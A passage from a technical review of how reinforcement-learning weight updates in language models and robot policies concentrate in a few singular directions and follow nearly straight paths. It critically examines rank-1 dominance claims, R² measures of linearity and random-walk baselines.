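The floor of this valley is the line x = 0. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length lies along x. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the next step changes x by 0.001 and y by only 0.00005. Random variation between batches keeps moving x away from zero, so the steps in x mostly cancel while the steps in y add up. Over 10,000 steps from (0, 1), y falls to about 0.37 and x typically stays within a few hundredths of zero. The cumulative update therefore points almost entirely along y, even though a typical single step has almost no y component.

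Two further results support this account. When Song and colleagues computed gradients on all the data, which removes the batch noise, the alignment with the dominant subspace disappeared, although the weights followed nearly the same path. They also found that in a small transformer, the effective learning rate of Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, averaged 0.0004 inside the dominant subspace and 2.66 outside it. Adam thus already scales up its steps more outside the subspace, but the loss still failed to fall when they restricted Adam to the subspace.

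Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reproduced both halves of the experiment, but runs that used only the bulk from the first step onward often diverged at larger learning rates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same pattern when several workers train separately and periodically combine their changes. In theoretical work, *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derived an alignment threshold that determines whether dominant-only or bulk-only steps are more stable.

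*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" differently, dividing weight space by how strongly the final weights depend on the initial ones. Training inside that bulk fails unless the subspace has around 4,000 dimensions, but the two results do not conflict because they concern different subspaces.

An update's leading direction may still be useful, because it differs from the dominant subspace. The dominant subspace comes from the curvature of the loss at one point and covers the weights of the whole network, while the leading direction comes from the net movement of one matrix over a whole run. The two are nearly perpendicular in the valley example, and Song and colleagues also distinguish the dominant subspace from the main direction of the training path. They cite Li and colleagues, who trained an image network without loss of accuracy inside a 15-dimensional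 subspace extracted from its own training path. The debate does show that a component's size alone is poor evidence of its usefulness, and that it is worth testing both keeping the component and removing it.

### Rank-1 dominance

Cai and colleagues ran the keeping test on language models. For each weight matrix, they computed the SVD of the cumulative update, kept only the rank-1 component, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the base model. They then compared this rank-1 model with the fully trained one on the same tests, mainly in math. On average, the rank-1 models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' performance, a result the paper calls rank-1 dominance. In three of the reinforcement learning methods, the rank-1 model could surpass the full one. Early in training, the rank-1 model scored slightly lower than the full model at the same checkpoint, but it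 later caught up.

The paper reports eight models and seven algorithms in its abstract but 13 models and ten algorithms in its introduction. The seven algorithms in the main experiments are five reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr.GRPO and DAPO), SFT, and distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another. The appendix adds DPO, a second form of distillation, and self-play in games, for a total of ten. Only six of the ten are reinforcement learning in the usual sense, and the average of 99.17% cannot include SFT or ordinary distillation, because their rank-1 models score close to zero.

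The percentage is also a ratio of two accuracies, the rank-1 model's divided by the fully trained model's. The abstract instead describes recovering over 99% of the performance gains. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, and the rank-1 model scores 79.3%. The ratio is 99%, but the rank-1 model has recovered 93% of the gain. Even the base model, before this training, would have a ratio of 88%. In an actual DAPO run, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already had 87% of its final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after a tenth of the training.

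A poker experiment avoids this difficulty because the model's win rate started near zero. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by self-play on Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, and tested it against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end. The final rank-1 model won 62% of its games, which recovers about 95% of the gain since that early checkpoint. This is slightly below the headline average, but it is stronger evidence that the leading direction can carry a learned skill.

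### What the enlargement changes

In the DAPO update, the rank-1 component had 19.3% of the full update's norm, or about 4% of its energy (the squared norm), so the enlargement factor was about 5.2 (1/0.193). The test therefore shows what the direction can do when amplified, which may differ from what it contributes in the trained model.

The difference could be large. Suppose, for simplicity, that accuracy rises in proportion to movement and that the directions act independently. If the leading direction produces the whole gain at five times its trained strength, it produces only a fifth of the gain at its trained strength, and the other directions produce the rest. The rank-1 model could get a perfect score in this case, but also in one where the leading direction produces almost all of the gain at its trained strength.

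As Cai and colleagues increased the amplification, accuracy rose quickly at first, then leveled off and peaked at about 0.7 of the full enlargement. With the average DAPO factor, that is about 3.6 times the trained strength. The trained strength is about 0.19 on the same scale. Ye and colleagues expect the component to have too little effect at that strength, so the rest of the update probably contributes much of the trained model's gain.

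In a single-direction ablation, Cai and colleagues also tested other singular directions one at a time. The leading direction performed best and performance declined with the singular value, but several of the other strong directions also improved reasoning substantially. Cai and colleagues infer that these directions, though perpendicular, contribute to one shared pattern of improvement. If so, the leading direction is the strongest of several directions that carry the improvement, and enlarging it makes up for the absence of the others.

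Another experiment also suggests that the direction may not be unique. Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train LoRA adapters that allow only one direction per matrix, and compared these directions with the leading ones from full training. The overall similarity was close to zero, although the output-side vectors matched better than the input-side ones. If the adapters learned the task equally well, more than one direction can carry what the model learned.

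What the model learns in these runs may also be simple enough for one direction to carry. Cai and colleagues gave the base model the first 20 tokens, roughly a sentence, of answers written by a rank-1 model and let it continue. The base model then performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. Many of the tokens on which the trained and base models disagreed were openers such as "Alright" or turning points such as "Wait". This suggests that much of the gain comes from starting a solution in a way that draws on abilities the base model already had.

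### Why SFT fails the same test

The rank-1 model failed almost completely for SFT and distillation. The table combines two sets of measurements by Cai and colleagues, with one run for each kind of training. The energy shares and factors follow from the norms they report. The last three columns give MATH-500 accuracy relative to the fully trained model after keeping only one direction, the strongest 10% of directions, or the strongest 90%.

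| Training | Update norm | Leading share of energy | Factor | One direction | Top 10% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 3.7% | 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 1.3% | 8.8 | 62.25% | 74.5% | 93.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 1.1% | 9.6 | 56.4% | 71.5% | 89.25% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 0.6% | 13.0 | 2.5% | 4% | 46.75% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 1.6% | 7.9 | 1.5% | 3% | 23.25% |

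Cai and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and distillation spread their improvements over many directions, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates them. Offline distillation trains the model on fixed answers from another model, and on-policy distillation trains it on corrections to its own answers.

The SFT score points to another explanation: the enlarged component destroyed skills that the base model already had, as well as failing to transmit what SFT had taught. A relative accuracy of 2.5% is far below what the model could do before SFT. The same base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 62% on MATH-500 after just 5% of a DAPO run, so it must have had considerable ability from the start. Even the 62.25% for DPO may be no improvement on the base model.

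Update size could explain this damage. The SFT update was about a thousand times larger than the DAPO update, and the test concentrated all of that size in one direction. Across the five runs, recovery falls steadily as the update norm grows. Recovery does not follow the leading direction's share of the energy, since offline distillation has the second-highest share and the worst recovery. With only five runs, on different models and data, this pattern is only suggestive. A fairer comparison would vary the amplification separately for each kind of training, or use SFT and reinforcement learning updates of equal size.

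In the SFT experiment, removing the weakest 10% of directions cut accuracy by more than half, even though the weakest 10% hold only about 0.1% of the energy in a random square matrix. By contrast, in Altaf's experiment on a smaller Qwen3 model, weakening the bottom 17% of directions to a fifth of their size left math accuracy unchanged. The two studies used different updates and edits, and no experiment has yet reconciled their results.

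### Keeping one direction during training

Ye and colleagues applied the test during reinforcement learning as well as after it. Every ten steps, their method, periodic rank-1 substitution, computes the SVD of each matrix's update since the start of training and replaces the update with its rank-1 component before training continues. Using GRPO with and without substitution, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

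Ordinary GRPO had clearly higher rewards during training but only marginally higher test accuracy. Ye and colleagues call this "implicit reward overfitting". In their view, the directions outside the rank-1 component raise the reward on the training questions without improving performance on new ones.

The result is compatible with overfitting but does not establish it. Ordinary GRPO did at least as well on the test questions, so the extra reward came with no visible harm. The substitution also lowers the training reward directly, because every ten steps it discards most of the update, and the model then generates the next batches without it. GRPO collects the reward for a question before it trains on that question, so during a first pass through the data, a higher reward can't come from having memorized the questions. A more direct test would score both finished models on the training questions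 and on new ones, using the same scoring rule.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn these tasks even when training repeatedly discards everything outside the leading direction. The discarded part seems to matter for other abilities, since both models also did markedly worse on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety. To check whether the repeated edits had caused the lower scores, Ye and colleagues applied the rank-1 edit just once to each of five fully trained models. The table shows the change in percentage points from the unedited model. IF-Eval tests instruction following, and the two MMLU tests cover general knowledge.

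| Model | IF-Eval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | −7.2 | −3.1 | −2.8 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | −6.6 | −3.1 | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | +3.0 | −2.6 | −3.5 | −3.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | −3.2 | +6.3 | +6.5 | +20.9 |

For the four Qwen-based models, 15 of the 16 scores fell. Many of the drops are not much larger than the reported margins of error, about one or two points per score, but their consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve abilities outside math. (One sentence in their conclusion gives this role to the rank-1 component, which contradicts their own results.)

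A comparison within their data suggests a different cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears to be the starting point of Qwen2.5-7B-R1. It scored 78.7% on IF-Eval, 74.6% on MMLU and 78.3% on SafetyBench, and the rank-1 model scored 4.0, 3.5 and 5.1 points lower. The starting model also lacks the update's weaker directions, so their absence can't explain why the rank-1 model does worse than the starting model, and the enlarged leading direction must do some damage. The weaker directions may offset this damage in the full model, or the leading direction may do only slight damage at the strength training gave it.

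The Llama model is an exception on three of the four tests. It went through SFT, then GRPO, then a second round of SFT on distilled answers, whereas the others had only RLVR. Ye and colleagues suggest that SFT had made the model lose some of its earlier abilities, and that the rank-1 edit restored part of them by discarding most of the change. That explanation fits the large gain in safety. In Cai and colleagues' run, the edit ruined a model with SFT in its history, but the Llama result means that this does not always happen. Ye and colleagues caution that the edited Llama model may not keep the reasoning skill it gained from reinforcement learning.

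### Replacing parts of a robot policy

The clearest test of both halves of an update comes from robotics. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In these models, a component called the action expert starts with random noise and refines it into a movement over a few steps. Its Timestep Modules adjust the calculation for the current step. They do not receive the image or the instruction, and they hold 15% to 28% of the action expert's parameters.

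Reinforcement learning produced unusually concentrated updates in these modules. For the model π0.5, 6 to 30 directions held 95% of the energy, compared with 250 to 650 after training on human demonstrations. Updates to the attention and MLP matrices remained spread out. To locate the gain, Oh and colleagues started from the fully trained model and restored either the Timestep Modules or all the other weights to their earlier values. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks and, in parentheses, the share of the gain that remained after each restoration.

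| Model and tasks | Before RL | After RL | Only Timestep Modules trained | Only the rest trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% (84%) | 90.5% (32%) |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% (97%) | 49.4% (15%) |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 69.6% (102%) | 54.6% (45%) |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.7% | 87.0% (97%) | 62.7% (3%) |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4% | 90.3% | 61.3% (19%) | 57.9% (10%) |
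| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO-Spatial | 75.6% | 85.0% | 84.8% (98%) | 84.6% (96%) |

For π0.5, the Timestep Modules account for most of the gain. The two halves' shares of the gain need not add up to 100%. In GR00T N1.5, neither half achieves much alone, so most of the gain depends on having both, while in GR00T N1.6 either half is nearly enough. With only the Timestep Modules trained, GR00T N1.5 has 68% of the final success rate but 19% of the gain, so a ratio of scores can overstate how much a partial model has improved.

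Oh and colleagues then split the Timestep Modules' updates by singular direction, apparently without scaling anything up. On ManiSkill, the top four directions alone gave a success rate of 88.4%, slightly above the 87.5% from the full updates. Removing those four and keeping the rest gave 53.8%. On MetaWorld, the top four alone gave 66.6%. Removing them gave 22.6%, far below the 42.8% from before reinforcement learning. Without the top directions, π0.5 did worse than before reinforcement learning on five of six sets of tasks, so the weaker directions can evidently do harm without the strong ones they developed alongside.

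The top four directions preserved a smaller share of the Timestep Modules' gain on the sets where that gain was smaller. They preserved 33% to 77% of it on the three LIBERO sets, compared with 89% or more on the other three.

This is firmer evidence than the language-model tests, because the strong directions produce the gain at their trained strength and removing them eliminates it. But the Timestep Modules are a special case because they receive only a handful of distinct inputs during reinforcement learning, one for each refinement step, so a few directions can change their response to every input. When Oh and colleagues trained on demonstrations using only those steps, the updates were also low rank.

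## How straight is the path of the weights during training?

A network's weights form a single point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves this point along a path. The path is straight if every cumulative update is a multiple of one fixed pattern of change. The weights can move along a straight path at varying speed, such as quickly at first and slowly later. A strictly linear path is straight and has constant speed, so that W_t = W_0 + tA for some fixed matrix A.

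Three research groups describe RLVR as linear, but they measured different things. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a line in time to each weight separately. Wei and colleagues fitted a line to the leading coefficient of the trajectory SVD, and Cai and colleagues related the leading left singular vector to the model's accuracy. All three report the coefficient of determination,

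R² = 1 − Σ(y_t − ŷ_t)² / Σ(y_t − ȳ)²,

where y_t is the measured value at checkpoint t, ŷ_t is the value on the fitted line and ȳ is the average. R² is 1 if every point lies on the line, and 0 if the line fits no better than a constant.

| Study | Quantity on the line | Fitted against | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Each weight | Training step | Near 0.8 |
| Wei and colleagues | Amount of the leading pattern | Training step | Above 0.98 for most matrices |
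| Cai and colleagues | Accuracy | Position of the leading left vector | 0.914 on average |

When a line is fitted to each weight's value against time, R² depends on both the shape of the path and the speed along it. Suppose a weight has the values 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15 at five checkpoints, moving half as far in each interval as in the one before. Its R² is 0.87. If every weight in the matrix slowed down in the same proportions, the path would be perfectly straight, but each weight's R² would still be 0.87.

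### A line through every weight

Wang and colleagues based their main result on checkpoints from DeepScaleR, a public RLVR run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems. For each weight, they fitted a straight line to its values across the checkpoints. The R² values clustered near 0.8, and more than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. For SFT, the R² values centered near 0.4.

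They then repeated the measurement across other models, datasets and algorithms. REINFORCE++ and GSPO are related to GRPO, but REINFORCE++ compares rewards across the whole batch instead of among the answers to one prompt, and GSPO uses the probability of a whole answer instead of single tokens. The token columns concern the model's outputs, which are discussed below.

| Model | Data | Training | Median R², weights | Weights above 0.7 | Median R², tokens | Tokens above 0.7 |
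|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | GRPO, rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.845 | 79% | 0.831 | 72% |
| Same | DeepScaleR | GRPO, rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.812 | 74% | 0.832 | 70% |
| Same | DeepScaleR | GRPO, rate 10⁻⁵ | 0.835 | 76% | 0.783 | 66% |
| Same | DeepScaleR | REINFORCE++ | 0.732 | 71% | 0.758 | 62% |
| Same | DeepScaleR | GSPO | 0.752 | 72% | 0.802 | 69% |
| Same | DeepScaleR | GRPO with plain SGD | 0.810 | 73% | 0.768 | 63% |
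| Nemotron-1.5B | DeepScaleR | GRPO | 0.757 | 73% | 0.732 | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork | GRPO | 0.862 | 82% | 0.835 | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Skywork | GRPO | 0.774 | 74% | 0.743 | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO-Math | GRPO | 0.868 | 82% | 0.829 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RLVR-IFeval | GRPO | 0.811 | 78% | 0.826 | 71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Skywork | GSPO | 0.750 | 70% | 0.781 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | SFT, rate 10⁻³ | 0.426 | 26% | 0.344 | 21% |

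The RLVR results are consistent, with every median above 0.7 across the 12 runs. The runs cover models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, two optimizers, batch sizes from 128 to 512, and both reasoning problems and an instruction-following dataset (RLVR-IFeval).

The comparison with SFT is weaker. Wang and colleagues say the SFT run used the same base model, but their table of settings lists a model and a dataset that none of the RLVR runs used. The SFT learning rate was also 1,000 times the usual RLVR rate, and 100 times the SFT rate that Cai and colleagues used. Within RLVR, a tenfold increase in the learning rate barely changed the median, which suggests that the rate alone may not explain the gap, but the SFT rate was still at least 100 times higher than the rate in any RLVR run. The evidence supports near-linear paths for RLVR and a much less linear path for one SFT run, but it can't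 show how much of the difference comes from the training objective.

R² also counts every weight equally, however little it moved. Wang and colleagues excluded weights that stayed constant, which could be a large part of the network if the checkpoints are in bf16. Rounding can affect the remaining weights too. If a stored weight changes only once, in a jump halfway through the run, its R² against time is about 0.75, above the threshold of 0.7. But rounding does not explain the whole result, because the average R² was still above 0.7 among weights that changed by more than 5%, which is far more than the spacing of bf16 numbers.

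Linearity was high in the attention and MLP matrices but low in the layer normalization weights, a small set of parameters that rescale the signals between layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these weights settle early in training. They also saw the model's weights deviate from their straight paths near entropy collapse, when the model's choice of tokens becomes almost deterministic and it stops exploring. They could not tell whether the deviation or the collapse comes first.

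Single steps can point in very different directions even when the overall path is nearly straight. Wang and colleagues report that the gradients' correlation with the dominant update direction is below 0.03, so each gradient is almost perpendicular to the path's overall direction. Suppose every step has length 1 and moves the weights 0.03 units along that direction, with the rest of the step in a random direction. After 100 steps, the weights have moved 3 units forward and about 10 sideways, but after 10,000 steps they have moved 300 forward and about 100 sideways. Such a path looks straight only when the checkpoints span many steps.

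### Linear changes in the model's outputs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model's behavior changes linearly during training. They had the base model write 64 solutions to each of a set of problems from AIME 2024, a US high-school math competition. They then computed the log-probability that each later checkpoint assigns to each token in these solutions, given the text before it. Using the same solutions for every checkpoint separates changes in the probabilities the model assigns from changes in the text it generates. Finally, they fitted a line to each token's log-probability over training time.

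The results resembled those for the weights, with medians between 0.73 and 0.84 in the RLVR runs. Tokens such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less probable. The probabilities that changed most tended to follow a line most closely, although some fluctuated widely. The probabilities of many tokens in the middle of arithmetic barely changed. The activations of selected neurons had R² values near 1 in every layer but the first.

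A transformer is highly nonlinear, so linear weights do not guarantee linear outputs. Wang and colleagues explain the result with a single linear layer, y = Wx. Suppose that its weights and its input both change at a constant rate, so that W_t = W_0 + tA and x_t = x_0 + tb. Then

y_t = W_0x_0 + t(Ax_0 + W_0b) + t²Ab.

Only the last term, which is quadratic, bends the path. It multiplies one change by another, so it stays small when both changes are small. If a weight of 1 grows by 1% over the run and its input of 1 grows by 5%, the linear terms add 0.06 to the output and the quadratic term adds 0.0005.

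In the layer Wang and colleagues examined, the quadratic term was negligible for every sample. The largest contribution came from W_0b, the effect of the original weights on a changed input. Most of the change in the layer's output therefore came from small weight changes in earlier layers, whose effects had accumulated in its input. The expansion does not cover the nonlinear parts of a transformer, but a smooth function is also nearly linear over a small enough range. The outputs therefore change linearly largely because the weights do and the changes are small, so they add little independent evidence about the path.

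### A line through the leading coefficient

Wei and colleagues asked how the weights move along the one direction that best describes the whole run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 500 steps on competition math problems and saved a checkpoint at every step. With the leading pattern P of the trajectory SVD scaled to length 1, its coefficient at step t is

c_t = ⟨ΔW_t, P⟩

the sum of the products of matching entries. A fitted line c(t) = at + b had an R² above 0.98 for most matrices.

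Wei and colleagues present this as a clearer regularity than the one Wang and colleagues found, but the two R² values are not directly comparable. A coefficient that combines many weights averages out their separate fluctuations. Suppose a million weights all drift at the same rate and independent noise lowers the R² of each to 0.8. The noise in their combined coefficient is 1,000 times smaller relative to the drift, so its R² is above 0.9999. The same path can therefore give 0.8 by one method and almost 1 by the other.

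The coefficient also doesn't measure movement outside the leading direction. In one MLP matrix from layer 14, the first component held 81.4% of the variance within the top five. The other four held 18.6% and moved less regularly. These are shares of squared distance, so the corresponding ratio of distances is the square root of 18.6/81.4, or 0.48. On a root-mean-square average over the checkpoints, the weights had therefore moved about half as far in the other four directions as along the leading one, not counting any movement in components beyond the fifth. Wei and colleagues accordingly describe the path in the full weight space as curved.

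The sideways movement seems to matter little for the trained skill. When Wei and colleagues kept only the leading component at each checkpoint, the models retained nearly all their gains in math accuracy. But they found signs that the direction is less stable in some model families than in others, at least when they estimated it from early in a run.

### A line between direction and accuracy

Cai and colleagues collected the leading left singular vector u_1 of each matrix at every checkpoint. They standardized each entry to have the same average and spread across checkpoints. A method called partial least squares then found the weighted sum of the entries,

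z_t = ⟨w, ũ_t⟩,

that varies most closely with the model's accuracy, where ũ_t is the standardized vector and w holds the weights of the sum. Finally, they fitted accuracy as a linear function of z_t. The average R² was 0.914, although the same introduction also mentions a value above 0.96.

This calculation doesn't use the training step, so it can't test whether the weights move at a constant speed. Suppose accuracy at four checkpoints is 40%, 60%, 70% and 75%, and the vector turns by 4, 2 and 1 degrees between them. Accuracy and direction then change in the same proportions, and R² is almost exactly 1, even though the turning has slowed to a quarter of its initial rate. The calculation also ignores the size of the update, because the vectors all have length 1.

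A high R² describes a direction that turns in step with accuracy, not one that stays fixed. If u_1 never turned, there would be no variation to relate to accuracy. The standardization hides how far u_1 turns, because a total turn of 1 degree can give much the same R² as one of 30 degrees. The method can also find a good fit easily, because each vector has thousands of entries and there are far fewer checkpoints, so the R² needs a noise baseline.

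Cai and colleagues also plotted the successive vectors in two dimensions and saw smooth, nearly linear paths. They used t-SNE, which tries to keep neighboring points together but does not preserve distances or angles, so the plots suggest gradual change but are poor evidence that a path is straight.

Cai and colleagues did not find this linear relationship for SFT or distillation. That agrees with the low R² that Wang and colleagues found for SFT, but it is a different kind of failure. Cai and colleagues report that SFT and distillation did not consistently improve reasoning. If accuracy fluctuates or hardly improves, a direction can fail to predict it even when the weights follow a straight path.

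MLP matrices, particularly those in the middle and upper layers, tended to have higher R² values than attention matrices. In matrices with low R² values, the leading vector often followed an irregular path with frequent changes of direction. Wang and colleagues found high linearity in both MLP and attention matrices, so the difference may lie more in how closely the leading direction follows accuracy than in how steadily individual weights move.

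Cai and colleagues ranked all the matrices by R² to test whether it identifies the ones that matter. They added the rank-1 updates of about a third of the matrices at a time to the base model, starting with the highest-ranked third and moving gradually down the list. Accuracy declined as they moved down. This supports a link between R² and a matrix's contribution, but groups near the top also contain more MLP matrices, which are larger than attention matrices in most models. Comparing matrices of the same type would separate the two explanations.

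### Signs of turning and slowing

Studies that compare directions between checkpoints show turning more directly. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the top 16 right singular vectors of each update with those of the final update. In on-policy distillation, where a model learns from corrections to its own answers, the subspace spanned by these vectors was close to its final position at the first measured checkpoint, while in SFT and RLVR it approached that position more gradually. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) reports that the leading directions follow a more stable and concentrated path in on-policy distillation than in reinforcement learning. By this measure, RLVR is less steady than on-policy distillation, and its leading directions turn before they settle. On the output side, Ye and colleagues also found that the left singular vectors of the rank-1 components become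 more aligned during RLVR.

The speed may vary too. *PRISM* (2026) tracked the distance of the weights from their starting point over 960 steps of reinforcement learning in two model families, IBM's Granite-3.3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H. The weights covered most of the final distance in the first 200 to 400 steps, after which the curve leveled off. At constant speed on a straight path, they would have covered half of it by step 480. The curves were nearly identical whether training started from the base model or from one that had already gone through an extra stage of training.

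This is evidence against constant speed in those runs, but it leaves open whether the path was straight. The weights may have slowed down along one direction, or random movement may have contributed, since it also carries weights away from their starting point quickly at first and more slowly later. *PRISM* also found that the set of changed weights grew over the run, but rounding alone could cause this even on a straight path.

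### The evidence against linearity

The most direct challenge to the idea that the path is straight comes from Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*. They fitted a line to the rank-1 subspace of the updates at the first ten checkpoints, used it to predict the next five, and computed R² on those five alone. On four models of different sizes, R² was below 0 for more than half of the parameter updates, and below −0.5 for some.

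R² can be negative here because the line is tested on points that were not used to fit it. A negative value means that the line predicted the five later values less accurately than their average would have, and nobody could have known that average in advance. Predicting later checkpoints is a much harder test than fitting a line to a whole run. Suppose a weight rises from 1 to 10 in steps of 1 over the first ten checkpoints, then rises by 0.5 at each of the next five, reaching 12.5. A line fitted to all 15 points has an R² of 0.98. A line fitted to the first ten predicts 15 for the last checkpoint, and its R² on the final five is −4.5.

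The result is therefore compatible with the high values that Wei and colleagues reported, but it shows that a good overall fit does not guarantee good predictions for individual parameters. It does not establish that the paths are strongly curved, because a weight moves only a short distance in five checkpoints and even a little noise can be larger than that movement. The rank-1 component can also jump when two directions of similar strength swap ranks.

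Chen and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the rank-1 subspace "does not evolve linearly". Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that not all rank-1 subspaces evolve linearly, which fits their evidence better. Their results may also describe only the start of training, since their main experiments saved 15 checkpoints over the first 150 steps, whereas Wei and colleagues analyzed 500 steps.

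Another of their measurements supports the idea that the early path bends. They divided the largest singular value of each update by the sum of all its singular values (unsquared, so the ratio is not a share of energy), and this ratio rose early in training. On a perfectly straight path, every update is a multiple of the same matrix, so all its singular values scale together and the ratio stays constant, whatever the speed. The rise means that the leading direction grew faster than the rest.

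## How straight would a random path look?

The natural noise baseline for a training path is a random walk, in which every step has the same length and a new random direction. It has no preferred direction, yet it scores high on several of the measures in the previous section. Random-walk values given below without a source are this reference's own calculations.

Random directions in a large matrix are almost exactly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem, t random steps of length 1 take the weights a distance of about √t from the start.

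### Overlap between checkpoints

On a random walk, ΔW_80 consists of ΔW_20 plus 60 steps that are nearly perpendicular to it. The dot product of the two updates is therefore about 20, the squared length of ΔW_20. For any earlier step s and later step t, the cosine is

cos(ΔW_s, ΔW_t) = s / (√s √t) = √(s/t).

This gives a cosine of 0.5 for steps 20 and 80, and 0.89 for steps 400 and 500. On a perfectly straight path, the cosine is always 1. A cosine of 0.9 would be strong evidence of a steady direction for the first pair of steps, but no evidence for the second.

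On a random walk of N steps, each step has a cosine of 1/√N with the total change, which is 0.03 for 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues found a correlation below 0.03 between gradients and the dominant update direction, so their result is compatible with no drift.

A random walk could also account for much of the fast early movement in *PRISM*. Over 960 steps, a random walk reaches 46% of its final distance from the starting point by step 200 and 65% by step 400.

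Comparing stretches that share no steps avoids the problem. The changes W_40 − W_0 and W_80 − W_40 have a cosine near zero on a random walk, so a clearly positive value is evidence of a lasting direction.

### A line through one random weight

Economists studied this problem decades ago because many economic series behave like random walks. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, showed that a straight line fitted to a random walk over time has an R² of around 0.44, however long the series. Standard statistical tests are also strongly biased toward finding a trend in it. Each value of a random walk is close to the one before, so the walk tends to drift to one side, and a sloped line fits part of that drift. The baseline R² is higher with very few points, at 0.63 for three checkpoints.

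The table compares Wang and colleagues' results with two random processes. The second represents a weight whose stored value, because of rounding, changes only once, with the jump equally likely at any time.

| Path | Median R² | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.44 | 26% |
| One jump at a random time | 0.56 | 26% |
| SFT, weights | 0.43 | 26% |
| SFT, token log-probabilities | 0.34 | 21% |
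| RLVR, weights (12 runs) | 0.73 to 0.87 | 70% to 82% |
| RLVR, token log-probabilities (12 runs) | 0.73 to 0.84 | 61% to 74% |

The SFT weights match the random walk almost exactly. Wang and colleagues describe the weights' path as having weaker linearity, but by this measure it has no detectable linearity. The training could still be systematic, since a weight that moves steadily in one direction and then back can have the same R² as one that moves randomly.

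The RLVR values are well above those produced by either chance process. The evidence comes mainly from the agreement across runs, not the huge number of weights, because the weights within a run do not move independently. In the extreme case where a whole network moved back and forth at random along a single line, every weight would have the same R², and that value would exceed 0.7 in about 26% of runs. All 12 RLVR runs had a median R² above 0.7, and the probability of this happening in 12 independent runs of the extreme case is about one in ten million.

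Two details of the method could have raised the baseline. First, Wang and colleagues excluded weights that never changed, which can favor weights with a single jump, but the second row shows that such jumps cannot produce the RLVR values. Second, they do not say whether their lines had an intercept, but a sensible fit requires one because they fitted the weights' actual values, which do not start at zero.

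The intercept matters because a random walk looks much straighter when the line is forced through the starting point. Across many random walks, the summed explained variation divided by the summed total variation is 0.6 with an intercept. Without one, and with variation measured from the starting point, the ratio is 0.8, which is close to the RLVR values.

The pooled value of 0.6 is higher than the average R² of 0.44 because it gives more weight to the walks that moved most. A random walk that happens to end far from its start usually looks straighter than one that ends nearby. This weakens two of Wang and colleagues' supporting results, because chance alone would produce some of both effects. They found an average R² above 0.7 among weights that changed by more than 5%, and that the token probabilities that changed most tended to be the most linear.

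A modest drift could produce the RLVR values. If a steady drift moves each weight 1.4 times as far over the whole run as the random steps typically do, the pooled R² rises from 0.6 to 0.8. An R² of 0.8 is therefore evidence of a trend, but random movement can still cause much of a weight's change.

### One leading pattern from a random path

The trajectory SVD has a much higher baseline. Suppose a path consists of three steps of length 1, each perpendicular to the others, like a route along three edges of a cube. The path turns by 90 degrees at every checkpoint. The dot products between its cumulative updates form the table

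| | ΔW_1 | ΔW_2 | ΔW_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW_1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ΔW_2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ΔW_3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The largest eigenvalue of this table is 5.05 and the eigenvalues add up to 6, so the leading pattern accounts for 84% of the energy. Its coefficients at the three checkpoints are 0.74, 1.33 and 1.66, and a straight line fits them with an R² of 0.97. So a path that turns at a right angle after every step appears to follow one dominant direction at a nearly constant speed.

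The result is similar for a long walk in many dimensions. The entry for steps s and t is always the smaller of the two numbers, and the share of energy in component k approaches

8 / (π²(2k − 1)²).

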